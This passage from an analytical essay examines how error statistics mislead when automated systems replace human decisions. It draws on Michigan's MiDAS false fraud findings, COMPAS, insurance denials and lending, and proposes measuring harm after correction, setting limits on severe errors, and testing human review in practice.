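These four sued, so they may not be typical. But findings that the agency reversed only in the summer of 2017 had stood for roughly two to four years. An average time to correction can mislead early on because it leaves out errors that haven't been corrected yet. In early 2015, it would have covered only the few people who had already won. A better statistic is the share of wrong findings that still stood after 30, 90 and 365 days, based on a random sample of findings checked for errors.

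The agency could also have tracked, from the first seizure, how much money it collected before any hearing. This total can be calculated without deciding who was guilty, and it shows how much harm errors can do before anyone has had a chance to find them. The agency took Bauserman's refund six months after he appealed, before any judge had heard him.

Court records give only indirect evidence of which figures managers watched. The tender for MiDAS, quoted in the district court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, called for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". CSG tracked the project's schedule, budget, costs and benefits. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who ran the agency from April 2014, received updates every week or two and testified that the system "did what we thought it was to do". A false accusation closes a case and creates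 a debt, so it looks like a success on measures of speed, automation and money recovered.

Stephen Geskey, who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud. He and a colleague examined whether the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and concluded that it did not. In August 2015, after staff reported that MiDAS was labeling matters such as late filing as fraud, Moffet-Massey switched off the automatic findings. The next month the US Department of Labor warned that software is not allowed to decide fraud, and the agency replied that it could find no such limit in the regulations.

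### Refunds, lawsuits and bankruptcies

In early 2017 the state settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collections and review the findings. A new law also barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had detected a discrepancy. By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million, and the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people (WKAR, 2017). The refunds averaged about $470 per reversed finding, far less than the agency had demanded, presumably because many people had paid little or nothing.

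Bauserman had sued in September 2015. The agency cleared him three weeks later and eventually returned his money, but his case continued because a refund does not compensate someone for losing the money without a fair chance to object. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for violating its constitution in this way. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create that remedy, and the third would have kept an older test and denied damages under it. About 40,000 workers could sue as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). In October 2022 the state agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

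Money could not repair all the harm. Three of the five plaintiffs in Cahoo's federal case filed for bankruptcy. They may have had other debts, and five plaintiffs are too few for a statewide estimate, but the fraud findings made bankruptcy less useful to them. In January 2017 the agency asked the bankruptcy court not to cancel Cahoo's debt, claiming she had committed fraud. About a month later it reversed the finding.

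Mendyk and Cole, the other two, signed agreements that spring admitting fraud. In return, the state accepted $6,794 from Mendyk for a debt of $23,305, and $7,524 from Cole for a debt of $21,570. A discount of about two thirds gives an innocent person in bankruptcy a strong reason to confess, so admissions like these are weak evidence that the original findings were right.

The agency did not always stop demanding money from people after clearing them. In July 2021, Bridge Michigan quoted a woman who had been cleared but was still disputing the agency's attempts to collect from her. The same article reported that staff now had to review every accusation of fraud.

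## What each field's statistics measure and leave out

The table below compares the eight cases, with the flagged outcome in brackets after each one.

| Case | Headline statistic | What it divides by | Error that goes unobserved | Who bears false positives; false negatives | What the flag says | Correction | Human comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (score of 5 or more) | False positive rate; precision | People with no new arrest; people flagged | Crimes without an arrest; judges' needless detentions | Defendant; victims of crime | Likely to reoffend | A judge may disregard the score | None at first; laypeople in later experiments |
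| Dane County (cash bail) | Difference in errors between score and judge | All cases | Needless cash bail | Defendant; victims and the court | May offend or miss court | A judge can lower bail but not return days in jail | A judge deciding without the score |
| Breast screening (recall) | Sensitivity; cancers found | Women with cancer; women screened | Overdiagnosis | The woman bears both | Needs another scan | Further tests for a false recall; up to three years for a missed cancer | Radiologists |
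| Utah prescriptions (escalation) | Agreement rate | Renewals the AI recommended | Wrong renewals that doctors also approve | The patient bears both | Needs a doctor's attention | A doctor for a needless escalation; often nobody for a wrong renewal | None for ordinary renewals |
| Lending (refusal) | AUC, Gini, default rate | Approved loans | Good borrowers refused | Applicant; lender and sometimes borrower | Poor credit risk | Another lender, or a dispute over wrong data | Loan officers, in a few studies |
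| Medicare Advantage (denial) | Reversal rate | Appealed denials | Wrong denials that nobody appeals | Patient; insurer | Care not covered | Appeal, about six days for nursing facility admissions | None |
| Content moderation (removal or ban) | Proactive rate; precision | Violations acted on; removals | Violations nobody finds; often, removals nobody contests | User; viewers and victims | From spam to child exploitation | Appeal, if the user can reach anyone | Moderators, in Meta's own tests |
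| Michigan (fraud finding) | Share of findings reversed | Findings reviewed | Before the review, false findings nobody appealed | Claimant; the state | Committed fraud | Appeal or review, 10 to 28 months in four known cases | None |

### Errors that nobody counts

In most of these cases, the institution measures its own losses better than the harm it does to the people it decides about. Lenders count defaults and insurers know what every approved claim costs, but neither routinely counts the people it wrongly turned away. In Utah's prescription pilot, the hidden mistake is a wrong approval, but it still harms the patient. Counting false positives more carefully would therefore help in bail, lending, insurance and benefits, but it would miss wrong approvals, the main danger in the pilot.

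Errors are much easier to uncover in insurance and benefits than in bail or lending. Courts would have to release some people they would otherwise detain, and lenders would have to lend to some they would otherwise reject, to get around the selective labels problem. Insurers and benefits agencies only need an independent reviewer to check a random sample of their files, so they have less excuse for not knowing their error rates.

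*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* attributes part of the problem to incentives. An organisation may spend too much on preventing mistakes that others would notice and blame on it, and too little on preventing other mistakes. Automation doesn't remove this incentive, because whoever designs or buys the software still chooses which errors to avoid. The article proposes that organisations disclose both error rates and justify any large imbalance between them, which it argues would reveal neither trade secrets nor ways to cheat the system.

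An imbalance may be justified. Criminal courts, for example, deliberately let some guilty people go free to avoid punishing innocent ones. Fear of complaints can also push an organisation to approve too many cases rather than too few. The main difficulty with the proposal is that an organisation can't disclose a rate it has never measured. The article suggests estimating error rates by reviewing some cases more thoroughly, which would work for insurance files but not for refused loans.

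The choice of denominator also favours one party's concerns over another's. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica contrasted the judges who use COMPAS with the defendants it wrongly classifies. A judge wants to know the precision, or how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend. A defendant who won't reoffend cares more about the false positive rate, or the chance of being flagged anyway. Similarly, an insurer can use a reversal rate to see how often it loses appeals, while a patient would want to know how often the insurer denies valid requests.

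### Agreement with people and agreement with outcomes

A machine can look poor when compared with human decisions and as good as a human when compared with outcomes. When the researchers behind the COMPAS experiment pooled their volunteers' answers, the group was right about 67% of defendants and COMPAS about 65.2%, according to Dartmouth. Yet the two agreed on only 69.2% of defendants. Together, these figures imply the following:

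| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers right | 50.7% | 16.3% |
| Volunteers wrong | 14.5% | 18.5% |

COMPAS and the volunteers disagreed about 31% of defendants, so someone who used the volunteers as the standard would conclude that COMPAS was wrong about all of them. COMPAS was right in nearly half of those cases. When COMPAS and the volunteers agreed, both were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

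Agreement with an AI is also a poor measure of how well people use its advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tested whether people accept an AI's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. They point out that how often people follow the AI does not show whether they can tell correct advice from incorrect. A doctor who approved every renewal would agree perfectly with an AI that recommended approving them all. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results are weak evidence of how well doctors or caseworkers would do.

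A weakness of testing against outcomes is that the result depends on which outcome the researchers choose. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm seemed fair. But Black patients tended to cost less than white patients with similar needs, because they faced more barriers to care. When researchers used more direct measures of health, they found large racial disparities.

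### Why error rates don't transfer between fields

Breast screening has the best evidence of the eight cases, largely because follow-up reveals most missed cancers. The relative weight of the two errors is also easier to set for screening, since the same woman may face either one and can say how many false recalls she would accept to avoid a missed cancer. A lender and an applicant have opposing interests, as do a defendant and a possible future victim, so no one person's preferences can settle the weighting in those cases.

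Even at equal error rates, mistakes in lending and bail would also cause different amounts of harm, because a refused loan applicant can apply to another lender, while a detained defendant can't go to another court.

The number of serious mistakes also depends on the number of decisions. If one decision in 1,000 were a serious mistake, probably none of Utah's first 250 patients would be affected. At the same rate, Medicare Advantage insurers would make about 53,000 serious mistakes a year, and a platform deciding on a billion posts would make a million. The Utah pilot could therefore have no serious mistakes at an error rate that would be unacceptable on a larger scale.

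How long errors last can matter as much as how many there are. If insurers reverse 1,000 wrong denials after six days each, the patients have waited 6,000 days in total. Ten false fraud findings that each last 20 months add up to about the same number of days. A day under a fraud accusation may also do more harm than a day waiting for a nursing facility, or less if the patient's recovery depends on prompt care.

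### What published evaluations report

Few research papers use measures such as the Brier score, which reward a model for giving accurate probabilities as well as for ranking cases correctly. Flores and colleagues found them in fewer than 15% of papers. Many more papers reported accuracy, including 55.8% of relevant papers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported the AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. These percentages are approximate because they come from a language model's answers, and the researchers checked only a handful of those by hand.

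Medical reviews also find that evaluations concentrate on a few measures. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) covers 247 studies. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* covers 187 studies in eye care, and *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* covers 115 models for use after diabetes in pregnancy.

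| Evaluations reviewed | Most common measure | Reported less often |
|---|---|---|
| Language models in health care | Accuracy, 58% | Management of high-risk uses, 8%; security, none |
| Language models in eye care | Accuracy, 94% | Comparison with ophthalmologists, 34%; real patient data, 24%; calibration, 3% |
| Models for diabetes in pregnancy | AUC, 94% | Calibration, 26%; decision curves, 9% |

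*Risk prediction models for mortality in patients with severe pneumonia* reviews models that predict which patients will die. Eleven of the studies it covers used decision curves, which show a model's net benefit, and only one reported accuracy. Medical researchers can evidently report net benefit when their field expects it, so the habit of omitting it is not universal.

Human baselines are often missing or poorly described. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images and text, and found no human baseline for 52 of them. Only one of the other 49 stated how long its human participants had to answer. A person given ten seconds per image would set a very different standard from one given ten minutes.

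Flores and colleagues' list of metrics doesn't include successful appeals or the time taken to correct an error, and neither do the categories that Matsuoka and colleagues used. The omission is understandable, because a model has no appeals process until an organisation uses it. But even a study that reported every metric in either review would omit much of what made Michigan's errors so harmful.

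### The case for accuracy and AUC

Researchers have good reasons to prefer these measures. Anyone with a list of decisions and outcomes can calculate accuracy without deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. People may never agree on that number, and a study that depended on one hospital's answer would be less useful to another. Matsuoka and colleagues defend accuracy and the AUC as objective measures that allow consistent comparison across studies.

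The AUC has further advantages in lending. *Class-Imbalanced-Aware Adaptive Dataset Distillation for Scalable Pretrained Model on Credit Scoring* (2025) uses the AUC because it needs no threshold, stays fairly stable when defaults are rare and measures the ranking on which lenders base their cutoffs. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) likewise prefers measures that cover every threshold. Such measures also let lenders with very different costs follow the same score over time. *Credit Scores* (2024) shows the Gini coefficient of a conventional credit score falling from above 0.7 to about 0.69 in 2011, after the financial crisis, and later recovering to 0.72.

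The AUC is meant to measure how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones, not how much harm its mistakes do. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* therefore rejects the common criticism that the AUC is misleading when the condition is rare. It recommends always reporting the AUC alongside calibration and net benefit, and warns that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. This advice is sensible. A county choosing between two risk tools could use the AUC to discard the one that ranks people badly, but would need other evidence before replacing its judges.

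The AUC also suits decisions with a quota. A hospital with a limited number of intensive care beds mainly needs to know which patients should come first. Flores and colleagues recommend the AUC for such decisions when the number of places varies. Most of the eight cases have no fixed quota, since an insurer can approve every valid request and a fraud agency does not have to accuse anyone.

The defence of accuracy is weaker, because accuracy is comparable across sites only when their base rates are similar. Matsuoka and colleagues treated accuracy and the AUC as equivalent when they put scores on a common scale, but a model that flags nobody can be highly accurate when the condition is rare, even though its AUC is only 0.5.

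A model with worse risk estimates can also have higher accuracy. Suppose each patient in a group has a 20% chance of cancer, and doctors should investigate anyone whose risk is above 10%. A model that correctly estimates 20% flags every patient and is right for about one in five. A model that wrongly estimates 5% flags nobody and is right for about four in five, but it misses every cancer in the group.

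*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports accuracy, precision and recall alongside the AUC, and chooses the threshold that gives each model the highest F1 score. That threshold determines how many good borrowers a model would refuse for each default it prevents, even though nobody has judged whether the trade-off is worth its cost. F1 is a poor basis for this choice. Of the 32 measures that *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* examines, F1 is the only one that neither favours correct probabilities nor has a clear purpose, either statistical or for weighing the consequences of errors.

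### Scoring over a range of costs

Flores and colleagues propose scoring a model by its average loss over a range of plausible cost ratios, as a compromise between choosing one contested ratio and choosing none. Experts who can't agree on an exact ratio can often agree on which ones are absurd, and the range excludes those.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if not. It is proportional to a model's loss averaged over every treatment threshold from 0% to 100%, including many that no doctor would use. A bounded version covers only a chosen range of thresholds. To calculate it, an analyst moves every prediction outside the range to the nearest end and adjusts for the smallest score then possible. If the range is 2% to 3%, predictions of 40% and 90% both become 3%, since both would lead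 to treatment at any threshold in the range.

Doctors can use models that predict breast cancer to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen, and the recommended risk thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. In one test, a model tuned to a 2% threshold had a lower AUC than the best conventional model (0.591 compared with 0.606) and a much worse ordinary Brier score. But its bounded Brier score was about 18% better within the recommended range. Choosing by AUC would have meant picking the model that did more harm at the thresholds doctors use.

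The method is less suitable for comparing a model with a person. It assumes that the model uses the best threshold for each cost ratio, but keeps a judge's past decisions fixed. This favours the model, because a judge who was told that detention had become more costly might also detain fewer people. Testing the model at the threshold a county planned to use would give a fairer comparison.

The bounded score also requires known outcomes, so it does not solve the selective labels problem.

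## Which statistics should govern replacement

An AI system should replace human judgment only if it reduces the harm that remains after appeals and other corrections, without making severe errors much more common or any group much worse off. An organisation could test this in five steps:

1. Discard systems that sort cases badly, using the AUC or accuracy.
2. Run the remaining system and the human process on the same cases.
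3. Count false positives and false negatives separately, and sort each by severity.
4. Estimate how much harm each process does after correction.
5. Check the results against limits, fixed before the test, on how much worse the AI may do on any severe error or for any group.

Accuracy and the AUC are useful only for discarding weak systems, because neither reflects how serious an error is. To compare a machine with a person, an analyst can plot the person's sensitivity and false positive rate against the machine's ROC curve. If the person's point lies above the curve, no threshold gives the machine both a higher sensitivity and a lower false positive rate than the person. That is a good reason to drop the machine, unless the organisation wants to flag far more or far fewer people than the person does.

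Accuracy is a safe basis for comparing systems only when they flag the same number of people. Otherwise it can rule out a useful system. In the Spanish breast screening trial, for example, double reading was useful but less accurate than recalling nobody would have been.

Frequent human error is a reason to test humans and AI on the same cases, but it isn't evidence that AI makes fewer errors. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines will improve on them. They add that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which an error table would omit.

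### Harm after correction

The harm that errors do after correction is

errors × [p × harm if reversed + (1 − p) × harm if not],

where p is the share of all errors that someone reverses. Suppose an error does 1 unit of harm if someone reverses it and 10 if nobody does.

| Per 10,000 decisions | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 500 | 300 |
| Share of errors reversed | 80% | 20% |
| Errors reversed | 400 | 60 |
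| Errors never reversed | 100 | 240 |
| Harm after correction | 1,400 | 2,460 |

The AI makes 40% fewer errors than the humans but does 76% more harm. It would do the same harm as the humans if the organisation reversed about 59% of the AI's errors, the value of p at which 300 × (10 − 9p) = 1,400. If the organisation reversed 80% of them, as it does for the humans, the AI's harm would fall to 840.

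Replacing people can easily lower p. Someone talking to an official can clear up a misunderstanding before the official decides, whereas Michigan sent questionnaires to online accounts that some people no longer opened. Automating the appeal as well could lower p further. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan for an AI tool to recommend rulings on unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and documents, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign each ruling, but a referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy, so agreeing would be much easier. If an agency used similar models for the first decision and the appeal, the appeal could repeat the first decision's mistakes.

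The reversal rate that agencies usually publish differs from p, the share of wrong decisions that are later corrected. If people appeal 22% of the wrong decisions and win 90% of those appeals, p is about 20%. To estimate p, independent reviewers must audit a random sample of decisions and also record which of the wrong ones were later corrected.

An organisation can also game p if a regulator sets a target for it. Suppose the AI in the table starts making 300 more trivial mistakes, such as rejecting forms over a missing middle initial, and staff reverse them all. The share of errors reversed rises from 20% to 60%, which would meet a 59% target. But harm after correction rises from 2,460 to 2,760 if each reversed mistake still does the person 1 unit of harm. A regulator should therefore judge the total harm and use p as one input in calculating it.

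The weights are open to dispute, since nobody can measure whether an uncorrected error is ten times as bad as a corrected one. Publishing the break-even ratio narrows the dispute. If h is the harm of an uncorrected error relative to a corrected one, the humans' errors do a total harm of 400 + 100h and the AI's do 60 + 240h. The totals are equal when h is about 2.4, so people who put h at 5 and people who put it at 50 can agree to keep the humans. If the break-even ratio falls within the range that reasonable people defend, the data can't settle the choice, and whoever makes it should state the ratio they used. Uncertain data may support only a one-sided statement, such as the Dane County finding that the judge was preferable at ratios of error weights of 1.78 and above.

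A single value of p for all errors would hide differences between types of error. Few people contest wrong approvals, so the share reversed is usually much lower than for wrong refusals. Severity also varies within each type. An organisation should apply the formula separately to each kind of error, with its own p and weights, and publish the separate figures before adding them up.

### Limits that savings elsewhere cannot buy off

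The simplest policy is to add up all the harm and choose the process with the lower total. This counts everyone affected, including the many people who suffer minor harms. It also lets enough small reductions in harm outweigh any severe harm. Suppose a platform treats a false accusation of child exploitation as 1,000 times as bad as wrongly removing a post as spam. An AI that avoided 20,000 wrongful spam removals could falsely accuse 19 more people and still have the lower total.

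A separate limit on false accusations would forbid this however many spam removals the AI got right. The best-known idea of this kind comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. That rule still combines both errors into a single total, because the court would accept one more wrongful conviction to avoid 11 wrongful acquittals.

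The ratio gives perverse results if it is treated as a quota of at least ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. A court with 10 wrongful convictions and 100 wrongful acquittals would meet the quota. If it halved its wrongful acquittals while its wrongful convictions stayed at 10, it would make fewer errors but no longer meet the quota. A limit should therefore apply to the severe error itself, so that the AI may not wrongly jail or accuse noticeably more people than the human process does.

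Such a limit needs less agreement than a total does, because people have to agree that some error is severe, but not how many minor errors it equals. Justice John Marshall Harlan, for example, wrote in a 1970 case that convicting an innocent man is "far worse" than letting a guilty one go free, without giving a number. A limit is also useful to someone who cares only about the total, because it caps the damage if the severity weights are badly wrong.

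No limit can guarantee zero errors. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that even the criminal standard of proof, guilt beyond reasonable doubt, allows some wrongful convictions. A ban on any increase in errors would rule out an AI that jailed one more innocent person in a million and prevented thousands of assaults. The limit therefore needs a small margin, set in advance as in the breast screening trials, and someone has to justify its size.

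Strict limits can also prolong human error. In the worked example, once the organisation could reverse 80% of the AI's errors, every further 10,000 decisions left to people would cause 560 units of avoidable harm. Huq describes how, in 2018, pressure from residents led Flint, Michigan, to abandon a machine learning tool for finding defective water pipes and return to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers tend to require a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works in fields such as health care and transport.

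This drawback is serious, but the limit can be designed to reduce it. The limit should be set relative to human performance, so that an AI doesn't have to meet a standard that people already fail. And if an AI exceeds the limit for one kind of error, automation should stop only for decisions that risk that error. If a platform's AI makes too many false accusations of child exploitation, for example, people could decide bans for that offense while the AI still removes spam.

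Limits for groups are harder to apply, because small groups give uncertain estimates. Suppose the humans and the AI each get 10 of a group's 200 cases wrong, and five of those cases are the same. Both error rates are 5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the AI being about 3 points better to 3 points worse. If the error rates stayed equal, it would take roughly 1,900 cases from that group to show that the AI met a limit of 1 point.

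If organisations must prove that the AI meets the limit for every group, a lack of data on the smallest group could keep a bad human process in place for everyone. Requiring critics to prove a breach instead would leave small groups with almost no protection. Organisations can reduce the uncertainty by sampling small groups more heavily and combining results from several sites or years. Where the estimate is still too uncertain, they should report that they have not yet shown that the AI meets the limit, extend its use gradually and keep checking.

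*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* proposes that a strong disparity between groups should create a rebuttable presumption that the organisation must disclose more about its system. This is a sensible rule while the figures are uncertain, because a suspicious gap would start an investigation without being treated as proof of discrimination. Disclosure could come in stages, with some details going only to a regulator, so trade secrecy would not justify withholding everything.

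### The three-part test in Mathews v. Eldridge

American law has a method for deciding how much protection against error a government agency owes people. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the government's decision to stop a disabled worker's benefits without first holding a hearing. The Court named three factors to weigh: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the current procedure and the probable value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It decided that a hearing before the cutoff was unnecessary, partly because such decisions usually rested on written medical reports and a worker who won later would receive back pay.

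Like a total of harm after correction, the test depends on how much a person stands to lose, how often the agency errs and whether a later remedy can repair the damage. Its advantage is that it also includes what one more safeguard would add. An agency that finds its AI doing too much harm could use the same reasoning to decide whether to improve the notices, hire more appeals staff or replace the model.

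The case also shows how easily reversal statistics mislead. Groups supporting Eldridge cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among appealed reconsideration decisions, while the government preferred 3.3%. The Court explained that 12.2% of all denials were reversed, and that leaving out the roughly three quarters of reversals made at reconsideration, where the median wait was two months, gave the government's figure. The Court called such figures relevant but "certainly not controlling", since people could submit new evidence on appeal and 30–40% of appealed cases involved a new medical examination.

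That caution was right, but leaving out the quicker reversals treats them as harmless and gives a poor picture of the later ones. Per 1,000 denials, about 89 people would have won within some two months and 33 only after a hearing, more than a year after the cutoff. If each waited that long, the first group lost about 180 months of benefits and the second about 400. The 3.3% who won after a hearing therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the lost months. Even 12.2% is the full error rate only if every denial nobody appealed was correct.

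Back pay may not repair the damage either. In dissent, Justice William Brennan noted that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that they all had to sleep in one bed. An agency can avoid some of this harm without a full hearing by delaying the penalty. Under American credit card law, for example, a cardholder may withhold a disputed amount while the card company investigates. Michigan could likewise have waited for the result of an appeal before taking anyone's tax refund.

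The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected soon after the ruling, in a passage that Huq quotes, that the test values procedures only for making decisions more accurate. Under such a test, a person's interest in being heard counts for nothing if a hearing would not change the result. This is a fair criticism of the three factors but not of the whole opinion, because the U.S. Supreme Court also described notice of the case against a person, and an opportunity to answer it, as the essence of due process. Michigan's fraud notices, which gave no reasons, would not meet that minimum. CISAC's *Challenging the Machine* likewise argues that the Constitution requires a chance to contest many automated government decisions.

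When courts apply the test to software, they should compare the cost of an audit with the errors it could prevent across all the cases the software decides. A hearing costs roughly the same for each claimant, so a court can sensibly weigh that cost against one claimant's losses, but auditing a program costs about the same whether it decides ten cases or 40,000. A $500,000 audit would seem absurd for one person's $7,000 claim, but across Michigan's roughly 40,000 automated fraud findings it would have cost about $12.50 each.

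The three factors are most useful for choosing safeguards once the harm is known. They are a weaker guide to whether an AI should take over, because they set no limit on the number of severe errors that savings elsewhere could justify. The test also applies only to the government, but many of the largest automated systems belong to insurers, lenders and platforms.

### A right to a human decision

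Some people think limiting errors isn't enough protection and want each person to have a right to have a human decide or review their case. Article 22 of the GDPR gives Europeans a version of this right. Huq rejects four possible justifications for it, and his main practical argument is that human review can increase errors. In 2005, the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from what Huq calls a very elementary algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply and almost doubled in some places. Studies have also found that probation officers made risk predictions less accurate when they overrode them.

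The arithmetic supports Huq where staff review every decision. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. The AI in the earlier example makes 300 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, so reviewers correct 90 mistakes but introduce 97 new ones. Even careful reviewers can add more mistakes than they remove when nearly all the AI's decisions are already correct.

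In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge an AI decision, modelled on due process, alongside rules for the system as a whole. They sort possible versions of this right along two scales, from fixed rules to flexible standards and from procedural to substantive rights. A right to contest changes which cases a reviewer sees. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people object, including 150 of the 300 whose cases the AI got wrong. The same reviewers would correct 45 mistakes and introduce eight or nine, so total errors would fall from 300 to about 264.

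Huq anticipates this reply and discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and a housing programme turned her down until one conscientious person looked into it. For every such person, he argues, there may be others who appeal without a good case and win. Wealth, education or social class may also predict who will appeal better than the merit of their case does. If the 1,000 people who object are no more likely than average to have been wronged, the reviewers correct nine mistakes and introduce about ten.

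The value of contesting a decision therefore depends on whether the people who object know something the system missed. An organisation can measure this by having independent reviewers check a sample of contested and uncontested decisions. The Michigan case suggests that objectors often do know something, since claimants whose wages the software had spread over the wrong weeks knew when they had lost their jobs. The person affected can know that the system has a relevant fact wrong even if Huq is right that new reasons are irrelevant when the law fixes in advance which facts count.

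Huq's best argument is that correcting one case at a time can leave a faulty system in place. If many people win appeals for the same reason, the agency should fix the data or the model for everyone, including those who never appealed. He therefore suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Besides giving accurate probabilities, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his aim as better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

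But a better system still makes mistakes, and someone like Taylor needs a way to get the ones that affect her corrected. Kaminski and Urban recognise that the right to contest and the duty to audit serve different purposes. In the harm formula, audits mainly reduce the number of errors, while contests raise p.

Some people also defend human review more for dignity than for accuracy. Huq answers that being judged in a few minutes by a powerful official can be humiliating, and that some people might prefer a machine. That is plausible for a benefits claim but less so for a prison sentence. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right has neither ensured accurate decisions nor protected dignity, and that the law needs other ways to support human agency. A person who can see the evidence, correct it and get an answer may have more control over the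 outcome than one whose file an official merely signs.

### Reviewers who miss the errors

Laws often assume that human review works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of the seven defines it precisely. Green found that most research contradicts the assumption that people can reliably review algorithms' decisions. People tend to accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and explaining how an algorithm reached its result has not fixed this. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

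Part of the difficulty is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green also warns that human review can protect the institution more than the public. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, both the system's suppliers and the police chief, who had himself said it was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the investigators.

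Some of Green's evidence is more encouraging. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and people use algorithmic advice better if they first record their own decision. The research also predates today's language models, which can give more fluent explanations but may be more persuasive when wrong. These exceptions are a reason to test human review in each setting.

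An organisation that plans to have staff check its AI should therefore test the AI and the staff together, under the workload and time limits the staff will have in practice. It can insert known errors and count how many the staff catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly change. If they catch few errors, the organisation shouldn't count their review as a safeguard when it estimates p. Green would go further by requiring agencies to publish evidence that the algorithm and any human oversight are suitable, and to wait for public approval before using them. This would slow adoption, but it would put responsibility on the people who choose the system.

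### Letting AI grant but not refuse

California's rule for insurers avoids much of this argument by letting software approve care but leaving refusals to clinicians. In effect, the insurer approves a request if either the software or a clinician would approve it. Debevoise & Plimpton recommend giving people and machines this kind of equal authority when both are accurate but make different mistakes, and when one error is much worse than the other.

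Under the compromise, the number of wrongful refusals cannot rise if people treat the remaining cases as they did before, so the organisation has to test only whether wrongful approvals increase too much. The compromise also eases the selective labels problem, because once a machine approves borrowers whom staff would have refused, the lender can see which of them repay.

A court could apply the same idea to bail. In the Dane County cases that the judge decided without the score, a rule that used the score only to release people would have changed 89 cash bail decisions and no others. The county would have seen how many of those 89 people committed new crimes, which at worst would have been all of them.

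The condition about the remaining cases may fail if staff come to expect those cases to be bad. Approvals can also do harm. Huq stresses that a benefit paid to someone who doesn't qualify may leave less for someone who does, and the Supreme Court made the same point in Eldridge's case. In Utah, a wrong renewal is the more dangerous mistake, but the rule protects against the less dangerous one.

The compromise is therefore a good starting point when a wrong refusal is much worse than a wrong approval and the institution can absorb most of the cost of wrong approvals. Insurance usually meets both conditions, and so would benefit fraud checks in which software could clear people but not accuse them.

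Refusals that are brief and easy to undo can still be automatic from the start. A bank needs to block a suspicious card payment within seconds, and Debevoise & Plimpton suggest letting the machine act first in such cases because a person can easily reverse the decision. A platform may likewise need to hide a suspected abuse image before anyone has looked at it. An AI should make lasting refusals or serious accusations only after passing the full test for those decisions, run with appeals working as they will in practice.
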